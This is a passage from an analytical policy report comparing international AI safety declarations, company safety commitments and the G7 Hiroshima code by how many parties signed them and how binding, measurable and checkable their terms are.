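| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 states and the EU | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | No | No, but a plan to define thresholds | A target date for proposals | No | Yes, in the most detail |
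| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | About 60 states, the EU and the African Union | No | No | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, Feb 2026 | 86 states and 2 organisations, later 91 in all | No | No | No | No | No |

The two texts with the most signatories leave out severe risks, as the claim about breadth would suggest, but so does the text with the fewest. The most detailed treatment of those risks came from a group of 27.

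### From catastrophic harm to voluntary projects

At Bletchley, governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and admitted that nobody fully understood what the models could do. Their promises were much milder. In the text the UK government published, they resolved to identify shared risks, develop "respective risk-based policies" and support a network of scientific research, but each country could still classify risks in its own way. The only date they gave was for the next meeting, in 2024.

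The official lists of attendees and endorsers at Bletchley each contain 28 states, but the lists differ slightly. Chile endorsed the declaration but is not on the attendee list, and New Zealand attended but did not join the declaration until October 2024.

Six months after Bletchley, the ministers in Seoul were more specific. They described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. Their statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes an "ambition" to develop proposals before the Paris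 summit almost nine months later.

Such a threshold could have become the AI equivalent of the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, because governments that agree on a measurement can then write rules about it. The Independent overstated the commitment when it reported that the countries would develop "an internationally recognised threshold", because the ministers had promised only to work on proposals for consideration. The Paris statement contains no thresholds.

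About 60 states endorsed that statement in February 2025. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 and Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61, not counting the EU and the African Union, which also endorsed it. The emphasis had moved to the diversity of the AI industry, inequality between countries, and helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Participants still wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, but they did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control.

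The New Delhi Declaration moved further in the same direction. The version published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), contains the word "voluntary" ten times but never "safety", "risk" or "harm". Governments mostly "take note of" projects, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging them without promising support. The projects include a charter on wider access to AI, a network of scientific institutions, and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks called the Trusted AI Commons.

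At Bletchley in 2023, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" especially urgent. They used similar wording at New Delhi in 2026, writing that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained important. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration, and the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public.

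### Who refused to sign

Only two of the five texts, those from Bletchley and New Delhi, list both the United States and China. China endorsed neither Seoul text, although MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that it attended the ministers' meetings.

China's reasons are unclear. It had accepted the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so the mention of severe risks alone probably did not deter it. The ministers in Seoul added plans for thresholds, outside evaluation of models, and cooperation between national AI safety institutes. China might have objected to any of these, or to being asked to endorse the ministers' work after the leaders had met without China.

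At Paris the positions reversed, and China endorsed the statement while the United States and Britain refused. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the Americans argued that excessive restrictions could hinder economic growth and that international policy should focus on more immediate concerns. Britain objected on nearly opposite grounds, saying that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address harder questions about national security.

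A stronger text might therefore have won Britain's signature while making America's even less likely. This fits poorly with the idea that the least willing party sets the terms. The Paris text was weak even though the government most hostile to regulation did not sign it, and Britain, which wanted more substance, did not sign either.

The United States returned at New Delhi without changing its view of global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The declaration came out the next day with the United States among its supporters, the Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2026) reported. Brookings (2026), an American think tank, inferred that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal governance structures. The declaration probably contains very little global governance, since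 a government that rejects it endorsed the text.

India sought a long list of supporters for the declaration. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had expected at least 70, according to Time, and the government delayed the declaration by a day to attract more. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and organisations supported the declaration when it was released. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later.

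The extra day changed the list of supporters but not the substance of the text. EU delegations already had a nearly identical version on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration (New Delhi, 18-19 February 2026)* (2026), and the later changes to the wording were mostly corrections to the English. Any bargaining over the substance had happened before the leaders met.

### Growth, politics or the hosts' agendas

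Within about two years, the summits grew, the American government changed and the hosts chose new subjects. Any of these changes could explain why severe risks disappeared from the summit texts. The order of events helps somewhat to separate these explanations.

France had chosen a different emphasis before the number of signatories rose. Bletchley had been the AI Safety Summit, but the leaders and ministers who met in Seoul in May 2024 were already calling the next meeting the AI Action Summit. Joe Biden was still president, and the American election was almost six months away. The Seoul summit had also ranked innovation and inclusivity equally with safety. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* adds that by the time of the Paris summit, France and the EU were turning from strict regulation towards investment to compete with the United States and China, a motive that does not depend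 on how many countries attend a summit.

Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. Kratsios later said that Vice President JD Vance used his speech there to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity". The speech came too late to affect the statement's wording, because the Council of the EU had circulated the text on 7 February, three days before the summit opened, as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The drafters may have softened it earlier in the hope of an American signature, but the United States did not sign.

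The case for American influence on the New Delhi text is stronger. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that the text's support for "industry-led voluntary measures" matched Trump administration positions. India wanted as many signatures as possible, and the United States had refused to sign the year before. A reluctant government seems to have set the terms by joining, as the theory predicts. But this would be the effect of one powerful government, and it could have happened in a group of ten governments.

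Broader membership would be responsible only if the newcomers opposed language about severe risks, or if the drafters expected them to. The February draft doesn't show who asked for what. Of the 28 states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed New Delhi's. Those 26 had accepted the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023, but one of them, the United States, had since changed its position completely. Their earlier acceptance therefore doesn't show that newcomers such as Russia, Iran and Cuba were the obstacle.

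Growth may have affected the agreements indirectly, by changing the agenda. Few of the 60 or so states that joined between Bletchley and New Delhi have companies that build frontier models. A threshold for severe risk would mostly apply to other countries' developers, while cheaper computing and training would benefit their own people directly. India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series, and it had good reason to write a declaration about access. If the agenda changed to attract or satisfy more governments, wider membership and the changed agenda are not really separate explanations.

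The summit series cannot show how much each of these mattered. It also cannot show whether growth makes an agreement less binding, because even the texts agreed by the smallest groups created no legal duties. EU officials handled the Paris and New Delhi texts under a procedure for non-binding instruments, as the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Austrian Parliament's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) record.

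### Two groups in Seoul

The two Seoul texts allow a cleaner comparison because governments endorsed them on consecutive days at the same summit, with the same hosts and American president. Ten states and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration. All of them also endorsed the ministers' statement, as did seventeen other states, including India, Saudi Arabia and Kenya.

The leaders referred only to a "broad range of risks". They supported common approaches to regulation, affirmed democratic values and noted the safety pledges companies were making at the summit. In an annex, they announced a shared ambition to build an AI safety research network, and said their steps "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks. The ministers described the risks in detail, planned the thresholds and set the target date. They also planned to share data for evaluating models and to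 work together on testing guidelines.

So the wider group produced the more specific text, the opposite of what the claim predicts. The original ten governments still named severe risks and planned thresholds for them after 17 others with varied interests joined.

Adding them did not necessarily make the text stronger. Leaders often endorse general principles and leave the detail to ministers, and the ten governments signed both texts, so they were willing to accept more than the leaders' declaration contained. Their ministers might have gone further if they had met alone. China did not endorse the wider group's text, so the agreement does not show that a text this detailed could have won the support of every leading AI power.

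At Bletchley, similarly, the full meeting described the dangers while Sunak's smaller group discussed testing with companies. The leaders in Seoul again concentrated on cooperation in research. Both summits seem to have left practical cooperation to the smaller group and the description of risks to the wider one. Scoring the texts as if each group had been trying to write the strongest possible agreement would miss this division.

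### The science report and the safety institutes

Governments also started work at the summits that a test of the declarations' wording does not capture. At Bletchley, Britain announced a report on the state of the science of frontier AI, led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI. According to CSIS, a panel of international experts was to produce it in two parts, with the interim version appearing at the start of the Seoul summit. The full version, called the International AI Safety Report, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and a second edition followed in February 2026, shortly before New Delhi. The report therefore continued to cover severe risks after governments had stopped mentioning them in their declarations.

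This project had wide support from the start, since every country at Bletchley agreed to nominate expert advisers. That was easier than agreeing on rules, because a government can nominate an expert without accepting the report's findings or acting on them. The work could still make later rules possible, because governments will need common ways to measure what a model can do before they can set a threshold.

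The national safety institutes do more of the practical measurement. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the British government told Parliament that its institute was the world's first and would test AI as well as research its safety. South Korea pledged to create one in 2024. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced plans on the first day in Seoul for the institutes to meet in San Francisco. They met there that November.

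Testing by these institutes is the closest the summit process comes to inspection. But the network does not give any institute the right to examine another country's models, and the leaders in Seoul agreed to share information only "as appropriate". A government can use this testing to learn about its own companies' models, but not to check what a rival is building.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government needed other states' consent to drop the word "safety". This makes it more likely that national politics, and not only the effort to get more states to sign, shaped the language at New Delhi.

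### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Early Swiss statements suggested a greater interest in rules. In New Delhi, where he announced the summit, President Guy Parmelin said it would deal with international law and emphasise commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. The United Arab Emirates, which will host in 2028, is to be a partner.

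The official plans of August 2026 are less specific about rules. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that outlast the summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). It has not announced a treaty or other binding text. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will coordinate the preparations. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government has ruled out sponsor influence on the agenda or the political results.

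Safety is at least back among the priorities. If Geneva attracts as many governments as New Delhi did and they name severe risks again, it will be harder to blame the earlier omission on the number of governments attending. If they leave those risks out, the result will be less informative, because the Trump administration will still be in office and could again be the reason.

The Swiss have described the guests mainly by category: governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. Officials said the summit would be an inclusive platform, according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*. They plan preliminary events open to all these groups, though attending one does not guarantee an invitation to the summit. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July 2026 that developing countries' participation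 in AI would be one of the main topics, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. His statement leaves open which governments will help write the text. One exception to the general categories is Pope Leo, whom the Swiss foreign ministry would like to attend, according to *Albert Rösti veut faire venir le pape à Genève en 2027* (Rauch, 2026).

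## Companies as signatories: the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had accepted a shared set of safety promises. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* called them "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". Britain added later signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to twenty.

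| Home country | First 16 signatories | Added later | Published a safety framework by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 9 of 11 |
| China | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 01.AI, MiniMax | 0 of 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | – | 1 of 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | – | 1 of 2 |
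| Canada | Cohere | – | 1 of 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | – | 0 of 1 |

The publication figures come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tally by an American organisation that evaluates AI models.

The companies' list was broader than the governments' in one respect. China did not endorse the ministers' statement in Seoul, but a Chinese company signed the commitments that week and two more followed. However, Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, have not signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. Tencent attended the Seoul summit but is not among the twenty signatories either.

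### What the companies promised

The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to monitor how close its models were to those thresholds. It would explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them.

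The company then had to say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It had to publish these plans as a safety framework by the Paris summit, nearly nine months later.

The commitments gave companies considerable discretion. Companies could withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They had to explain how outsiders would help assess their risks, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none would. Their approaches could also "evolve in the future" if the companies published their reasons.

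Even so, the commitments do better on the four questions than any declaration from the AI summits. They were not binding and set no common limit, but they required every company to set its own and specified that the company or outsiders should be able to assess whether a model had crossed it. They also had a firm deadline. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, although the public would mostly have to rely on the company to learn whether it was following it. The ministers who met in Seoul the next day said only that they aimed to develop proposals on thresholds.

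### Why companies could accept more

Companies risked little by signing, because breaking their promise could bring embarrassment but no legal penalty. Governments also sign non-binding texts, however, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

The companies also did not have to agree on a common threshold. Each set its own, an extreme form of differentiated terms, so a reluctant company did not lower the others' standards. The naval powers had argued for weeks over one another's quotas, but nobody at Seoul bargained over the thresholds, so a cautious company had no way to make a careless one stricter.

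The resulting thresholds are hard to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes Microsoft's system of four risk levels, in which models with low or medium risk can be released and those with high or critical risk need further review and safeguards. Amazon instead looks for capabilities that could cause significant public harm if misused. The naval powers had avoided this problem by agreeing on a common way to measure a ship's weight.

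Some companies had already done much of what they promised. Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, noted in the British press release that OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. The commitments were shallow for these two companies, in the political scientists' sense that they required little change, but they may have required more of others. At least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, over half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul deadline of February 2025 probably helped, though new laws were also beginning to require such documents.

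### Who published a framework

Two days before the Paris summit opened, METR listed published policies from half of the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. On 19 February, the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the sixteen had not met every part of the commitment. Its statement, reproduced in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), named Mistral but also Meta and xAI, which had published policies, so the group did not regard publication as enough.

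By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The following summer, the Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu had still published nothing, about sixteen months after the deadline.

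Of the American signatories, 82% published a framework, compared with 60% of all signatories. Wider membership went with lower compliance, though it did not visibly weaken the text of the commitments. It also led three non-American companies, Cohere, G42 and Naver, to publish frameworks.

Nationality may not be the reason for the difference. Most of the leading developers are American, and the commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models might have thought the promise hardly applied to it. Regulation also differs. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give EU officials a framework, whereas the companies promised in Seoul to publish one.

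### What independent reviews found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

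All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate in terms that an outsider could verify. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The low scores suggest that many of the thresholds fell short of the Seoul text. They do not show that the companies were careless, because the standards are demanding for a young industry and the study graded what companies wrote rather than what they did.

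Some companies outside the leading group wrote stronger promises on particular points. G42 scored 90% for committing to annual external audits, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading companies could learn from such examples, but that companies with less capable models may face less pressure to act on what they publish.

Signing is also a weak indicator of the quality of a company's safety planning. In the July 2026 index, a panel of seven experts gave a D-minus to the frameworks of both Zhipu, which had signed, and Alibaba, which had not. Mistral, another signatory, received an F, as did DeepSeek. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-minus.

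A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard it is to check compliance even when a framework is public. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". It then released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. No independent body could rule on whether that satisfied the promise.

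### Retreat from the promise to stop

Several companies later weakened their frameworks. In the February 2025 version of its framework, xAI committed to having outside testers try to defeat its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the August version, it said only that it "may" do these things. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had described a model that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 of its framework drops that example and refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

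Google DeepMind also began to allow the release of a model on the grounds that it adds only a small risk relative to competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues warn that under this sort of rule, one company lowering its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. This partly undoes the advantage of separate thresholds, because the least careful company can again influence everyone's terms. Stelling and colleagues found no clear public justification for the changes at either company, although the Seoul text required companies to give reasons.

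Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI. It replaced that promise on 24 February 2026, arguing in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Anthropic now separates plans that it expects to carry out whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

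The new policy is weaker in some respects, but it added risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a published list of safety goals. It also kept a numerical test for automated research, namely whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. METR's *Published company policies* lists four later versions, up to 3.4. Still, a promise that depends on what competitors do is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise to stop, which had no such condition.

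Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The 14-inch limit on battleship guns in the 1936 treaty was conditional in the same way, and it lapsed when Japan refused it. Neither arrangement can bind its members if an important outsider refuses. By July 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute.

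Meanwhile, some governments were making frameworks compulsory. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains unclear. The law may also give companies a reason to write vaguely, since they draft the promises that the state would enforce. Still, it gives legal force to a practice that the Seoul commitments helped to spread, without needing the consent of all twenty companies or their governments.

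### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general. The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All six had already signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks.

The accord is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December, the White House announced dates for implementing it. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external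 auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that internal safety teams are also due by the end of December.

| Text | Signatories | Binding? | Measurable limit? | Deadline? | Can others check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | No | No, but a plan to define thresholds | A target date for proposals | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | No | Each company sets its own | Yes, February 2025 | Publication can be checked, conduct mostly cannot |
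| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | No | None reported | Yes, December 2026 and January 2027 | Partly, through outside auditors |

The main gain from the narrower list is outside auditing, which the Seoul text left optional and which Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had barely mentioned in their frameworks. Because the companies will hire the auditors, the value of the audits will depend on who the auditors are and what they may see. The accord also involves a single government with authority over all six companies. That government could later turn the promises into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering this.

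For now the companies largely supervise themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In October, a government body called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that it commissioned a study of AI risks and began work on an incident-reporting system.

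The accord leaves out fourteen of the Seoul signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, and every developer outside the United States. These omissions matter little for auditing, because an American company can admit an auditor whatever its Chinese competitors do, but they would matter much more for a promise to slow down. The reported terms include no threshold at which a company must stop, so the accord does not replace the promises to pause that companies had weakened.

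An agreement between companies to slow down would also raise a legal problem that governments do not face when they limit their own fleets. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that these positions all depended on several companies in several countries stopping together under verifiable terms. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, xAI's parent business, claiming that company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

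Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, since publicly supporting the same policy does not amount to making a deal, but it shows the legal risk of a joint limit. Companies that set separate thresholds, as at Seoul, are probably safer from such claims than companies that agree on a common pace. A government may need to impose a common pace instead.

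### Shipbuilders and the Geneva conference

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes that leading AI companies join the core group at future summits, or attend as observers if only countries can be members. It argues that including them is crucial because of their role in developing advanced AI. Shipbuilders had no such place at the naval conferences, although the treaties determined how much work they would get.

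In 1927, the American shipbuilding companies Bethlehem, Newport News and American Brown Boveri took part in the Geneva naval conference through a lobbyist, William Shearer, whom they paid to attend. He supplied journalists with material hostile to Britain and to an agreement. The arrangement became a scandal in 1929, when Shearer sued the companies for about $250,000 in fees he said they still owed him. President Hoover publicly demanded an explanation, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings.

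The inquiry established that the companies had paid Shearer about $25,000 for his work at Geneva. Their executives said they had sent him only as an observer. The evidence that he wrecked the conference was much weaker. Shearer boasted of his influence, but he was suing for more money, which gave him good reason to exaggerate. Fanning attributes little of the failure to him, and the dispute over cruisers is enough to explain it.

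Shipbuilders were left out of the naval conferences but still lobbied. Their signatures were not needed on a treaty, because governments were the customers for warships and could carry out a limit by ordering fewer. Frontier AI companies have many private customers, so a government that wants them to stop building a model needs either their consent or a law.

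## The G7 Hiroshima Process and other small groups

Nearly seven months before the companies made their promises in Seoul, the G7 wrote a code of conduct for the same sort of developer. The G7's members are the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. *Economic Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, traces the work to the May 2023 Hiroshima summit, where the leaders called for talks on governing generative AI, which produces text and images. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, they published the code and a set of guiding principles. In December they added principles for everyone who builds or uses AI.

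The code lists eleven actions. Developers should look for risks before and after releasing a system, publish what it can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect their models from theft and, where possible, mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. The risks to look for include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. The G7 therefore named several severe risks before the larger group at Bletchley did. But the code sets no thresholds, and developers can decide how to carry out each action.

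The G7 countries have about a tenth of the world's population. Neither China, the other main home of frontier developers, nor any developing country took part in the drafting.

### Supporters after the fact

To gather supporters for the process, Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting in Paris on 2 May 2024. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, according to CFISS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*. Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam joined later that year, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. A separate Partners' Community admits companies, international bodies and nonprofits.

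| Date | Countries and regions in the Friends Group | Organisations in the Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Not yet launched |
| October 2025 | 58 | 26 |
| March 2026 | 66 | 38 |
| August–October 2026 | 70 | 52 |

The latest Friends Group figure consists of 69 countries and the EU, so a little over a third of the UN's members have joined.

Countries can join without passing a law or making their companies follow the code. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Supporters* (2025) describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit" of the process. The G7 started small and admitted others later, but in the theory behind that approach, newcomers must first become willing to accept the founders' strict rule. The G7 process had no such rule, so the group's growth is not evidence that more countries have agreed to be constrained.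 It is better evidence of legitimacy, since dozens of governments have endorsed a text they did not write.

The group's activities are similarly undemanding. At its second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an action plan made up mostly of workshops, seminars, training courses and websites. Japan's communications ministry, a Singaporean regulator and a South Korean preparatory school are to lead a study of how the Hiroshima framework fits with other rules. The nonprofit SaferAI offered a workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI, the item closest to the concerns raised at Bletchley. Several companies listed things they were already doing. Anthropic's entry, for example, consists of its existing safety publications and its reports on carrying out its Responsible Scaling Policy.

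### Reporting to the OECD

There was no way to tell whether anyone followed the code until 7 February 2025, when the OECD opened a reporting framework on its website. Developers can choose to answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first version covers seven areas: identifying risks; managing risks and securing systems; disclosing information about models; governing the organisation and handling incidents; helping people recognise the developer's AI-generated content; supporting safety research; and serving wider human interests.

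The Japanese communications ministry's descriptions of the scheme became milder as the launch approached. In June 2024 it described the scheme as "monitoring" the code, that December as checking "compliance", and by February 2025 as reporting the code's "application". The change may only be a matter of drafting, but "application" is more accurate, because the developers assess themselves and the OECD does not audit their reports.

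Nineteen organisations submitted reports in the first round, in April 2025. By October 2026, 31 had reported under a revised version of the framework, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven were Japanese companies both times, so the number from elsewhere doubled from 12 to 24. 春夏冬 points out that adding countries to the Friends Group will not by itself produce more reports. The figures support this, since the group has 70 members but the framework has only 31 reports.

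A published report allows some checking. If a company claims to test its models for a particular danger, customers and journalists can ask for the results, and a rival's fuller answer can make a vague one look bad. But an outsider cannot confirm from the report alone that the tests took place, and a company can choose not to report at all. The number of reports therefore measures participation and is weak evidence of how carefully the participants behave.

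Judged by the four questions, the Hiroshima code is not binding, sets no measurable limit and has no deadline, but compliance can be partly checked through the reports. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary but had stronger written terms, because they included thresholds and a deadline.

### Why seven allies chose voluntary terms

The G7 did not agree on strong terms, even though it is a group of only seven friendly states. One obstacle was that these allies regulate AI differently. In 2023 the EU was completing a binding AI law, while the United States and Japan had nothing comparable. Because a single code had to suit all of them, the least willing members set its terms, and a voluntary code required the least of governments without such a law.

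China's absence may also have made a burdensome limit unattractive, since it would not have bound Chinese developers. However, there is no direct evidence that the G7 considered a binding limit and dropped it for this reason. In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, described the process as a rather incremental attempt at global regulation and a sign that Japan wanted to influence how other countries regulate AI. A code that others could easily adopt suited that aim.

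Voluntary terms are also normal for AI forums of every size. Natorski finds that companies and civil society now take part in many of them, but that governments still control the agenda, negotiations and implementation. The forums mostly produce soft law, meaning commitments without legal force. The G7 is an informal club that usually issues statements rather than treaties. The Hiroshima code is therefore good evidence that a small membership is not enough to produce strong terms, but weak evidence that the small membership made the terms worse.

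### The G7 returns to severe risks

On 20 October 2026, the G7's digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier AI. France, which held the presidency, then issued a chair's statement covering cybersecurity, unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and misuse of models for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The declaration from the much larger New Delhi summit, eight months earlier, covered none of these dangers.

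The United States attended both meetings under the same president, so a change of government cannot explain the difference. Frankness may have been easier in a small group, but it is also easier in a chair's statement, which summarises a discussion and does not need every government's endorsement. American policy had also changed since February, as the White House Accord showed, and at Seoul in 2024 the wider group had been the franker one. The October meeting therefore only slightly strengthens the case for small groups.

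The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before a model's release, and called for a common approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. They considered a new high-level group to connect the G7's existing working groups on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create it. They preferred to build on existing work, including the network of national testing institutes, technical standards bodies and the Hiroshima reports. The statement does not limit what developers may build.

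France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the same meeting, but only for a separate discussion of protecting young people online, a problem that every country has. The G7 kept the more sensitive subject of AI security for what the chair's statement called like-minded countries. The OECD was the only participant in that discussion from outside the G7 and the EU, which left out even South Korea, a former summit host.

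### The United States and China

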